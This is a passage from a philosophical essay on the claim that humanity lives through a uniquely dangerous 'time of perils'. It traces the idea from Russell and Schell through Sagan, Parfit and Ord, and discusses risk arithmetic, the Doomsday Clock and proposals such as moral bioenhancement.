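# The claim that humanity is living through a period of unusually high existential risk

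## What it means to say that the present is unusually dangerous

Since 1945, many scientists and philosophers have argued that humanity is living through the most dangerous period in its history, because it has acquired the means to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control them. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) called such a period the "time of perils". The philosopher Derek Parfit (2011) wrote that people now live during the "hinge of history". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) calls the period the Precipice in his book *The Precipice*, and dates it from the first atomic test in 1945.

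The three phrases are not quite synonyms, though writers often treat them as such. Each combines several claims about how large a risk is, where it came from and what will happen to it. A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest.

### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. An existential risk is a threat that could cause one. Used without "an", "existential risk" also means the probability of an existential catastrophe.

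Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave an early definition of this kind, covering any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes most of the horrors of history. Bostrom did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, since humanity could eventually recover from either. Ord divides the remaining cases into three types, in which the world is permanently left with no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation trapped in a terrible form.

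Extinction alone is a poor match for what worries people, although it would be much easier to define. Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only from the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for wellbeing, that need not be terrible. Some outcomes that people survive also seem about as bad as extinction. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the whole world.

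Greaves therefore leans towards counting as an existential catastrophe any event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, with premature extinction as the benchmark. She accepts that "large fraction" is vague and that either 50 or 90 percent would do. The benchmark also presupposes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some theories of population ethics do not support.

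The breadth of the concept causes trouble when people compare estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity for subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and the median expert at 6 percent. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander (2023) compared these results with Ord's estimate of one in six. He described Ord's number as a 16 percent chance of extinction, and so found it 16 times the superforecasters' figure and about two and a half times the experts'.

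Ord's one in six is an estimate for existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. If, for illustration, collapse and dystopia made up half of that risk, Ord's figure for extinction would be about 8 percent, still eight times the superforecasters' number but less than one and a half times the experts'. Most of the apparent disagreement with the experts would then come from the difference in definitions. The definitions imply only that existential catastrophe is at least as probable as premature extinction. How much more probable it is depends on how likely the other outcomes are, which extinction forecasts don't cover.

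The tournament's separate question about "catastrophe" covered the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimates of its probability were 9 percent for superforecasters and 20 percent for experts. These are not estimates of existential risk, because humanity could recover from many events of that size.

### Natural risk, anthropogenic risk and risk per century

Natural risk comes from asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards that would exist without people. Anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, such as nuclear war or the release of an engineered pathogen. Humanity has survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, which is decent evidence that they are unlikely to end it in any given century. It has lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years and with some other technologies for much less, so its survival so far is weak evidence that anthropogenic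 risk is low. Ord holds that anthropogenic risk overtook natural risk with the first atomic bomb.

To compare periods, researchers usually use per-century risk, which is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses a per-century risk of 20 percent to make "existential risk pessimism" concrete, his label for the view that risk this century is very high. If the risk stayed at 20 percent, humanity would have an 80 percent chance of surviving one century, a 51 percent chance of surviving three and an 11 percent chance of surviving ten. The chance that the catastrophe happens in the third century would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent. This is lower than 20 percent only because humanity might not survive the first two centuries, not because the third is safer. A prediction that the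 world will become safer therefore has to mean that the per-century risk will fall.

Small differences in a constant per-century risk also greatly change how long humanity can expect to last. If the risk is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is four at 20 percent and 999 at 0.1 percent.

### Four claims in one framing

The opening pages of *The Precipice* put forward four claims in quick succession:

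- Existential risk is high now.
- It is higher than it was in the past.
- The cause is destructive power that has outgrown the moral and institutional safeguards on it.
- The danger is temporary. Over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future.

These claims fit together well as a story, but evidence for one is not always evidence for the others. For example, a risk can grow a great deal and remain small. If per-century risk had gone from one in a million to one in a thousand, it would have risen a thousandfold, and humanity would still be very likely to survive this century. Somebody could reasonably call that trend alarming while denying that the present is very dangerous in absolute terms.

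The claim about causes is separate. Someone could agree that risk is high and has risen, but doubt that a shortage of wisdom explains it. Perhaps institutions have improved a good deal since 1945, and risk is high because some technologies would be dangerous in any society that people could realistically build. Humanity's power could also grow faster than its wisdom without existential risk being high, if the resulting weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people but could not end the species or its prospects.

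"Temporary" is the most ambiguous of the four words, because even a high and constant risk is temporary in the trivial sense that it ends when the catastrophe happens. At 20 percent per century, that takes five centuries on average. Ord calls the present situation "unsustainable", which is compatible with a good ending or a bad one. The time of perils hypothesis is the stronger and more hopeful claim that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Ord calls that later state existential security, meaning that risk is low and stays low enough for humanity to survive in the long run.

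Usage is not uniform here. *Time of perils*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the hypothesis simply as the view that people now live in a period of unusually high existential risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in *Charting the precipice*, builds in the later fall to very low levels, and so does Thorstad. His version has three quantities: the number of perilous centuries *N*, the per-century risk *r* during them, and a much lower post-peril risk *r*ₗ afterwards. The chance of surviving *T* centuries, where *T* is larger than *N*, is then

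(1 − *r*)ᴺ × (1 − *r*ₗ)ᵀ⁻ᴺ.

Someone who thinks people are no wiser than they were in 1945, and unlikely to become wiser, could still expect existential risk to fall. The EA Forum entry quotes a list of reasons from the researcher Carl Shulman for expecting it to approach zero within a few centuries. Several are technical, such as cheap and ubiquitous detection of pathogens, or settlements in space that would survive a disaster on Earth.

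### Three histories of risk

People who agree that risk is high this century can still disagree about the risk in other centuries. The table shows three views. Its per-century risks are invented, and only illustrate what each view implies. In the last row, the perilous period covers this century and the next.

| View | Risk per century before 1945 | Risk this century and next | Risk per century after that | Chance of surviving 2,000 past centuries | Chance of surviving the next 100 centuries |
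|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk was always high | 20% | 20% | 20% | about 1 in 10¹⁹⁴ | about 1 in 5 billion |
| Risk has stepped up for good | 0.01% | 20% | 20% | 82% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| Risk is high now but will fall | 0.01% | 20% | 0.1% | 82% | 58% |

Someone who thinks that risk was always high agrees that it is high now but denies that the present is unusual. On this view, 1945 was not a turning point, and modern weapons do not explain the danger. This is the hardest of the three views to believe, because it implies that humanity has been extraordinarily lucky to survive so far. A defender could reply that only survivors can look back, which does weaken survival as evidence against the view. But they would still have to explain what threatened to wipe out humanity in, say, the tenth century.

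The view that risk has risen permanently is consistent with everything in the framing except the claim that the danger is temporary. Someone who holds it can agree with Ord about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and the gap between power and wisdom, but see no reason to expect the gap to close. In a more pessimistic variant, risk keeps rising, so the present is more dangerous than the past but safer than the future, and is therefore not the most dangerous time in history. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, stresses the word "unusual" because the present has to be compared with the future as well as the past.

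Whether the danger passes makes an enormous difference to the last column. The second and third rows are identical up to the end of the next century, so we can't tell them apart from humanity's track record or from any estimate of present risk, however good. The case that risk will fall has to rest on arguments about what would cause it to fall, and these are what Thorstad criticizes. He grants, for the sake of argument, that risk is very high this century, but disputes that there is good reason to expect it to drop soon to a very low level.

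### A dangerous time and an influential time

The time of perils is a claim about risk, while the hinge of history hypothesis is that people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than people at almost any other time. Parfit did not separate the two, calling the period both dangerous and decisive. MacAskill separates them by measuring a period's influence as the expected good a person could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, as opposed to investing it for later use.

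A period can be dangerous even if nobody alive can reduce the danger. If astronomers found a swarm of comets that had a one in three chance of sterilising the Earth within fifty years, and nobody could build the technology to deflect it in time, that period would be as dangerous as any, but its inhabitants would have no influence over whether humanity survived. MacAskill says that high risk in such a case would be of historical interest but would have no bearing on what people ought to do. Not knowing about an opportunity can also leave people without influence. MacAskill describes a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. In his terms, the moment is "pivotal" but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into expected good.

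MacAskill describes what he calls the Value Lock-In view, which holds that people will at some point invent a technology that lets whoever is alive then fix their values in place indefinitely. The technology would most likely be artificial intelligence that exceeds human abilities. Those people would have immense influence even if humanity were in no danger of extinction.

An influential time is harder to separate from a dangerous one when the danger is existential catastrophe and not just extinction. If the values that became fixed in place might be terrible, the result could be a permanent dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe, so the influential time would also be dangerous. A time can be influential without existential risk only if all the likely outcomes keep most of humanity's potential intact and the choice is between a good future and a better one.

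In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) identifies another difference between the two ideas, based on MacAskill's wording. MacAskill asks whether people today are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live, so his hypothesis assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time. For Parfit, that survival is in doubt. Mogensen draws the odd conclusion that people who knew they lived at MacAskill's hinge would have no urgent reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century, whereas at Parfit's hinge few things would be more urgent.

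## How the idea took shape, from the atomic bomb to Parfit

The first warnings that humanity might destroy itself were about a single weapon, the atomic bomb, held by a few governments. Over the next sixty years, writers broadened these warnings into a general claim about technology, and some also predicted that the danger would end if humanity survived it.

### Russell and the hydrogen bomb

The philosopher Bertrand Russell opened his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind* by predicting that, barring some unforeseeable event, the century would end in one of three ways. Human life would be over, the survivors of an enormous loss of life would have fallen back into barbarism, or a single world government would control all the major weapons.

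At that time the United States and the Soviet Union had only atomic bombs. By the end of 1953 both had tested hydrogen bombs, and in 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll dropped radioactive dust on Japanese fishermen outside the area American experts had thought dangerous. Russell (1954) based his argument on this fallout in *Man's Peril*, a BBC talk with an estimated audience of more than six million. He called the obliteration of great cities "one of the minor disasters", because the world might recover from the loss of London, New York and Moscow within a few centuries. But a hydrogen bomb that exploded near the ground would throw radioactive particles into the upper air, he said, and nobody knew how far they would spread. He said the best authorities agreed that a war with such bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race.

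Russell thought a ban on the bombs would be useless because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out, so people had to give up war itself. He asked whether humanity was so short of wisdom that its own extermination would be the last proof of its "silly cleverness". Philosophers such as Günther Anders and Hans Jonas also contrasted wisdom with cleverness. If people chose well, Russell expected future triumphs to far exceed those of the past. In the talk, though, safety depends on a political decision, and he did not describe the danger as a phase with a likely length.

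Russell reworked the talk into *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which ten scientists signed with him, including Albert Einstein shortly before his death. The Manifesto was more cautious than the radio talk. It described the largest possible bomb as 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, down from 25,000 times in the talk, and warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes how carefully Russell drafted the text to make it acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain, so he may have softened the wording simply to get scientists with different politics to sign. The Manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957 to discuss radiation and the control of nuclear weapons.

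By 1967 Russell was less cautious. In *The Last Essay* he called it "practically certain" that the next serious war would exterminate humanity, and added that he would not waste time proving it.

### What the Doomsday Clock measures

Chicago scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover. According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, she set the hands at seven minutes to midnight partly because it looked good to her. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move them until he died in 1973. A board of 18 experts now decides, and announces the time every January.

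The board compares the present with earlier years and does not calculate a probability. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told the podcast Big Brains in 2021 that she asked the board each year whether humanity was safer or at greater risk than the year before, and how the present compared with the whole life of the Clock. The answers can rank years by risk, but they cannot show whether two minutes to midnight means twice the risk of four. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* criticized the Clock's "faux precision" and noted that Langsdorf's choice had left her successors plenty of room to move the hand back but only a few minutes to move it forward. Since 2020 the board has set the Clock in seconds.

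Midnight at first stood for nuclear war. In 2007 the Bulletin began to take account of climate change, which, as Bronson has conceded, has no clear moment of before and after. Its list of threats now also includes biotechnology and artificial intelligence. On 27 January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. The Bulletin's statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), blames growing aggression and nationalism among the major powers. It cites three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers in 2025, the approaching expiry of the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, record levels of carbon dioxide, and the use of AI in defence. It also warns about mirror life, synthetic cells made of mirror-image molecules, which might evade the natural controls on their growth and spread through every ecosystem.

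The Doomsday Clock's settings reflect slow political trends and may not capture the most dangerous weeks. The hands stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and at 17 minutes in 1991, after the superpowers agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals. They did not move in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists changes in 1960 and 1963, both made because relations had improved.

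The Clock is also meant to change behaviour. Atkins (2023), in *What is the Doomsday Clock?*, quotes the *Bulletin*'s first editor's aim to "frighten men into rationality", and Bronson said the Clock is "built to alarm us so that we pull it back". The 2026 setting is decent evidence that a well-informed group thinks things are getting worse, but very weak evidence about the probability of an existential catastrophe, which neither of the board's two questions mentions.

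### Schell and knowledge that nobody can unlearn

The journalist Jonathan Schell proposed a second clock to go with the Bulletin's, showing how much time people could be *sure* they had left before a nuclear holocaust. With missiles ready to launch, it would show no time at all. If governments stored the warheads away from the launchers, it would show how long it took to put them back, and if they destroyed every weapon, how long it took to build new ones. Good political arrangements might add decades or even centuries. But Schell thought no generation could ever retire the clock, because humanity would always be able to destroy itself.

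Schell's (1982) main addition to Russell, in *The Fate of the Earth*, was to trace the danger, which Russell had blamed on war, to scientific knowledge. Schell imagined a world council with the power to do anything necessary to prevent nuclear extinction. The council could destroy the weapons, then the factories that made them, then the factories that built those factories, and then burn the blueprints. Even then, people who still knew the physics could rebuild everything within a few decades. He wrote that to be safe by technical means alone, "we would have to disarm matter itself".

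If the danger lies in knowledge, it is not limited to one weapon. Schell observed that biology had until recently seemed the benign science and physics the dangerous one, but that genetics had made this doubtful. Terrorist groups, as well as states, might one day build bombs. He described nuclear war as the worst of many threats that human power posed to the natural world, including global warming. The researchers Van Munster and Sylvest argue that today's concern about human-caused extinction owes more to this Cold War link between bombs and the environment than recent writers on the subject tend to admit.

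Schell was also more careful than Russell about whether nuclear war would cause extinction. Russell had feared fallout, but by 1982 that danger looked much smaller. Schell reported a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that worldwide fallout from a 10,000-megaton war would raise the cancer death rate by about 2 percent. He therefore relied on other effects, such as damage to the ozone layer and the collapse of ecosystems. He accepted that there were reasons to think extinction unlikely. A war might not happen, the two sides might not use all their weapons, the global effects might be moderate, and the ecosphere might withstand even extreme effects.

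Schell then argued that people had to act as though they knew that nuclear war would end the species, because the stake was in effect infinite and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. But if every fraction of an infinite loss is equally bad, then a one in a billion chance of extinction is as bad as an even chance. A treaty that halved the risk would have achieved nothing, yet Schell himself welcomed such treaties.

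A different argument in *The Fate of the Earth* has held up better. Schell compared two cases. In the first, a war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors. In the second, a substance makes everyone sterile but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone's life being shortened. He concluded that extinction involves a separate loss, that of all the generations who would have lived, and called it the "second death". The argument does not depend on infinite stakes or on any particular estimate of the risk.

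Brian Martin replied in *The fate of extinction arguments* that Schell's case for a significant chance of extinction through nuclear war does not stand up to examination. Even if Martin is right, Schell's claim about knowledge can still be true of another technology.

### How the danger became temporary

Two years after Schell's book, Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He said it in passing, to explain why the part of morality that deals with future generations matters so much. The remark does not mention danger, but it limits the period to a few centuries.

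In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan imagined a sequence of events that might be common in the universe. Life evolves on a planet, then intelligence, then technology, and the inhabitants discover that knowing nature's laws lets them save and take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

Sagan mentioned no particular weapon or government. In his account, any species that does science faces the same test, whatever its politics, and the Cold War is one example. He also described the danger as one a civilisation can get past, which Schell had denied. But the passage is conjecture, because nobody has observed another civilisation. Nobody knows what share of them survive, or whether those that limit technology keep those limits permanently.

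One reason to expect the danger to end is that the technology that creates it also offers a way out. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) reads Sagan as saying that humanity is the first species on Earth able to destroy itself and also the first able to protect its future by settling other planets. Schell had rejected this idea because people who fled in spaceships would take with them the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. His objection shows that every settlement would be in danger, but not that they would all be destroyed together, which extinction would require.

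In the 1990s the philosopher John Leslie, known for a statistical argument that humanity may end soon, called the next century and a half "a period of grave danger". He thought that if people survived it, humanity would have an excellent chance of lasting many thousands of years more.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees worried less about nuclear war than about small groups, or even careless scientists, who might release something lethal. One of his examples was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to obtain the Ebola virus in the 1990s. Rees thought that by 2003 the cult could have made the virus in its own laboratory, with ingredients and instructions from the internet.

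If many people can cause a catastrophe, the total risk can be high even when almost all of them are sane and careful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 groups have the means, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of using them, through malice or by accident. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Russell could appeal to a handful of governments, but Rees was concerned with many more actors, so he wanted worldwide regulation of some kinds of research and control over who has access to it. Like Sagan, he also favoured expansion into space.

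In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit combined most of these ideas. He wrote that science and technology had changed the world faster than ever before and that people would soon have even greater powers. If they acted wisely over the next few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and their descendants could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill thinks that Sagan influenced Parfit, and the 2011 passage reads as if he did. MacAskill also points out that Parfit asserts the claim in his published work without arguing for it.

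Parfit did offer an argument in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015. He said that human history might soon end in many ways, though probably not through nuclear war, and that the simplest was a really large asteroid. He concluded that the present was the most dangerous period because the situation would be less critical once people had spread to other planets. The asteroid example shows why humanity would be safer if it spread out, but not why people now are in more danger than their ancestors were, since an asteroid was as likely to strike in Roman times as it is today. To show that the danger had increased, Parfit needed the human-made threats that Russell, Schell and Rees had described.

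### Existential moods

Émile Torres, a historian of the subject and a critic of longtermism, has tried to explain why societies become more or less worried about extinction. In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) introduced the term "existential mood" for a public mood that rests on shared answers to questions such as whether extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether it could happen soon, what could cause it, and whether people have discovered all the possible causes.

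Torres (2026) argues in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, a September essay about alarm over AI, that almost everybody in the West believed for most of history that humanity was indestructible. The essay starts with the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who thought that human beings would disappear but always return in a cosmic cycle. Christianity then made even a temporary disappearance almost unthinkable, because such a disappearance had no place in God's plan. In Torres's account, belief in a final extinction became possible only as Christianity retreated in the nineteenth century. In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and realised that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. Doom then seemed certain but distant, as it did to a young Russell, who wrote in 1903 that all human achievement must end in the death of the solar system.

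Torres's questions also show what was new about Russell's position in 1954. Humans could now cause their own extinction within years, and they could still prevent it. The answer to the last question changed too with Schell and Rees, who both expected science to keep producing new means of destruction.

This history does not justify dismissing present fears as the latest mood, because some of the largest shifts in mood followed real discoveries. People began to fear the death of the Earth after learning some physics, and worldwide fallout after seeing what had happened to the fishermen near Bikini. Moods can also make people too calm. For more than a thousand years, Europeans felt sure that humanity would endure, but their reasons had nothing to do with asteroids or volcanoes. Torres does not dismiss present fears either, and writes that the world's predicament has grown worse since 2017 and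 is probably deteriorating faster.

The relief of the 1990s is harder to judge. The board had good reason to move the Clock's hands to their safest setting ever in 1991, because the risk of war depends on intentions as well as on the number of weapons. But Schell's second clock would hardly have moved, since by the Bulletin's count more than 40,000 nuclear weapons still existed in 1995.

### Whether earlier alarm counts against present alarm

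Russell's 1950 forecast that the century would end in extinction, barbarism or a world government was wrong. In 2021 UnHerd, a British magazine, suggested ten reasons why. One was that nuclear deterrence worked, and another was that fewer countries built the bomb than people had feared. The most disturbing was that Russell was almost right. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

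His warning of 1954 was different because it was conditional. He said that if there was a war with hydrogen bombs, it was quite likely to kill everyone. No such war has happened, so the claim is untested, but the absence of war is some evidence about how likely one was. Suppose that every year since the Manifesto had carried a 10 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. The chance of 71 years without one would be about 1 in 1,800, so the risk was almost certainly not that high. At 1 percent a year the chance would be 49 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would be 93 percent. The record therefore favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one, although a risk of 1 percent a year would make such a war more likely than not over a century.

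The fact that only survivors can look back weakens even this evidence. Schell similarly remarked that sudden shocks to the environment cannot have wiped out all life in the past, or "we would not be here to reflect on the subject". The problem is smaller for predictions of nuclear war, since most such wars would probably leave survivors to write about them. It is severe for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to read one that came true. Any list of past extinction predictions will therefore contain only failures, including any that were reasonable when people made them.

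The better reason to doubt present alarm is that the science behind the earlier alarm changed. Russell reported that the best authorities were unanimous and that "the men who know most are most gloomy". They were gloomy because of worldwide fallout, but within thirty years researchers had found that it would kill far fewer people than he feared, and by 2015 Parfit did not think that nuclear war would end human history. This is a reason to ask anyone who reports a gloomy consensus about a newer technology exactly how it would kill everyone, and how much of that anybody has checked. It is a weaker reason to doubt that new technologies are dangerous at all, because an engineered virus has little in common with radioactive dust.

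The claim also became harder to test as it became more general. Russell named a weapon and a date, so people could see by 2000 that he was wrong. Sagan gave no date. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, so a few more decades of survival will do very little to confirm or refute his claim.

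## The claim that power has outgrown wisdom

Russell, Schell and Sagan described different dangers, but all three thought that people had gained powers they could not be trusted to use well. As an argument, the idea has three premises:

- Humanity's power to destroy grows quickly.
- The traits and institutions that restrain the use of that power grow slowly, if at all.
- A wide enough gap between the two makes an existential catastrophe likely.

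The conclusion that the present is dangerous also depends on the gap between power and wisdom already being wide enough, a premise that writers often leave out.

Power and wisdom have no common unit, so the gap between them can't be measured directly. One way to make it more precise is to consider the many small groups that worried Rees. Suppose the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe grows by 10 percent a year, while better morals, laws and policing cut each group's chance of causing one by 2 percent a year. While the total risk is small, it grows by about 8 percent a year and doubles roughly every nine years, even though each group is becoming safer.

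Destructive power can grow because weapons become stronger or because more people can get them. The strongest bomb ever tested exploded in 1961, and there are far fewer nuclear warheads now than in the 1980s. The claim that power is still growing quickly therefore rests mostly on wider access to weapons. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2011) write in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that a few states could destroy the world in the middle of the twentieth century, and that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so in the twenty-first, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

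A widening gap between power and wisdom need not raise the risk of catastrophe if vaccines, pathogen detectors and other protections that science produces improve fast enough. But Bostrom has argued that there may be inventions that would devastate almost any society like today's. If so, the risk depends heavily on which inventions people happen to make.

### Imagination, foresight and institutions

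Writers who agree that something lags behind disagree about what it is, and therefore about what would help.

Günther Anders thought that people's power had outgrown their imagination. He wrote of a "Promethean gap" between people and their products. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* finds several forms of it in his 1956 work, including gaps between production and imagination, doing and feeling, and knowledge and conscience. Anders thought people could make hydrogen bombs but could not picture the results. In a passage that Dawsey (2026) quotes, he wrote that they can kill hundreds of thousands "but cannot sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse". On this view, better leaders would not solve the problem. In his "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which the website Aphelis excerpts, Anders described the people who control the bomb as no more competent than anyone else,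 through no fault of their own.

According to Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*, Anders called the nuclear era the "Last Age" because he thought the bomb would always threaten to end it. Schraube explains that Anders wanted a "moral imagination" that would reconnect what people make with what they can picture. This would probably help, but it may not be necessary, since an officer can obey a rule that two people must turn their keys together without being able to imagine a million deaths.

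Hans Jonas worried more that people could not predict the effects of their technology than that, like Anders's bomber, they could not take in effects they knew about. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier systems of ethics dealt mainly with effects that were close in space and time. Modern technology affects people who will live much later, and the ability to predict its effects has not kept up with the ability to cause them. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out what those effects will be, and that when humanity's survival is at stake they should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. This rule is hard to apply because there are often bad forecasts both for using a technology and for restricting it. A ban on some kinds of virus research might prevent a laboratory accident, but it might also delay a vaccine.

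In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that even informed and imaginative people could neglect existential risk, because protection from it is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose a system for detecting new pathogens would cost $20 billion and spare the world $100 billion in expected harm, spread evenly by population. The United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people, would gain $4 billion. Even India, with about 18 percent, would gain only $18 billion. No country would find it worthwhile to pay for the system alone, although the benefit to the world would be five times the cost. Ord adds that most of the people who would benefit from avoiding an existential catastrophe have not been born, so even governments that shared the cost perfectly would spend too little if they counted only their own citizens. As an example of this neglect,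 he notes that the body supporting the global ban on biological weapons had a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

I think this is the most convincing of the accounts, but it can't explain everything.

American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that price, cutting the chance that all 340 million Americans die by one in 10,000 would be worth about $340 billion to Americans alone. If a government could buy such a reduction cheaply but does not, free-riding does not fully explain why. The government either does not believe the estimates of risk or suffers from something like the failures that Anders and Jonas described.

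### Moral motivation

Persson and Savulescu argue at length in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that people often know what they ought to do but do not care enough to do it.

Their argument starts from the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Most of their readers could drive a car into a crowd on any day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many people at once. They compare a life to a house of cards, because removing one card brings it down, while keeping it up requires all or most of them to stay in place. A nuclear superpower could cause "Ultimate Harm", making worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever, but nobody could guarantee that such life continues forever.

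The philosopher John Harris called the claim about harm "manifestly absurd". One of his counterexamples was vaccination against smallpox, since permanently preventing a disease should save at least as many lives as the disease used to take. Persson and Savulescu reply that the eradication campaign took ten years and had to cover every country, whereas terrorists who released the virus in major airports could kill as many people much faster. Harris has a point about the size of the benefit, since smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century and at that rate would have killed almost 150 million more since 1977. But the effort required matters more for the risk of catastrophe, and Persson and Savulescu are right about that, because an attack might take only a few people while eradication took worldwide cooperation.

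The next step in the argument is that human morality evolved in small groups whose members all knew each other. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), Persson and Savulescu describe people as caring most about family and friends and hardly at all about strangers. People also respond more to one concrete individual than to statistical lives, and more to the near future than to the distant one. Sotala's summary of the problem in *Book review* (2012) is that climate change and weapons of mass destruction call for sacrifices on behalf of everyone, which individuals and states are very unlikely to make.

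Persson and Savulescu doubt that liberal democracies will restrain themselves, because their governments depend on voters who have the same moral psychology as everyone else. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes their suggestion that democracy may "bring history to an end" by failing to prevent disaster. As evidence that motivation falls short of official morality, they point out that only a few rich democracies give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, a target the United Nations set decades ago.

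Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral education is probably not enough, and that scientists should look for drugs, forms of brain stimulation or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. The proposal's appeal is that better motivation would help with many problems at once, including unforeseen ones. They call it "cautious" because they regard biomedical methods as one of several means, though probably an indispensable one, and they admit that no treatment exists for many of the relevant traits.

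Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that much of moral enhancement must be cognitive enhancement, and he feared that biological methods would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as people who are already good, and nobody thinks those people are unfree. This answer is reasonable if people choose the treatment, but weaker if the state imposes it. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* argues that the treatment would have to cover a whole society to do what its advocates want, and that this would somewhat undermine political equality.

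Moral bioenhancement might not stop terrorism even if nearly everyone received it. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy humanity if they could. A treatment that cured 99 percent of them would leave 80, who would probably include those most determined to avoid it. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* adds that the treatment could make some kinds of malicious people more dangerous. For example, it might do so to someone who believes, out of compassion, that human extinction would end suffering. Climate change is a better target, since a modest shift in the average voter might be enough to change policy, but it is less likely to cause extinction than an engineered pandemic.

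The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan deny that people's concern for others is so narrow by nature. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect a predator. They argue that people's concern widens if they grow up without disease, scarcity or threats from other groups, so social reform should work better than drugs. Persson and Savulescu reply that parents still favour their own children when no outsider threatens them. They are surely right about parents, but humanity can survive that favouritism if societies can widen their concern far enough to support the necessary policies. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* similarly argues that what matters is whether a disposition can change, not where it came from.

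*Moral enhancement won't work* (Andersson 2014) suggests the most awkward objection, which is that the moral failings enhancement is meant to fix would also lead people to reject it. Voters who will not accept higher fuel prices for the sake of strangers seem unlikely to accept a drug that would make them willing to do so. Persson and Savulescu's account of the problem is therefore much stronger than their solution, although research into the solution could still be worth its cost.

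### How to tell whether wisdom is keeping up

If "wisdom" just means whatever keeps humanity safe, the claim that too little of it leads to catastrophe is true by definition. A useful measure of wisdom must be something people can observe before they know how things turn out.

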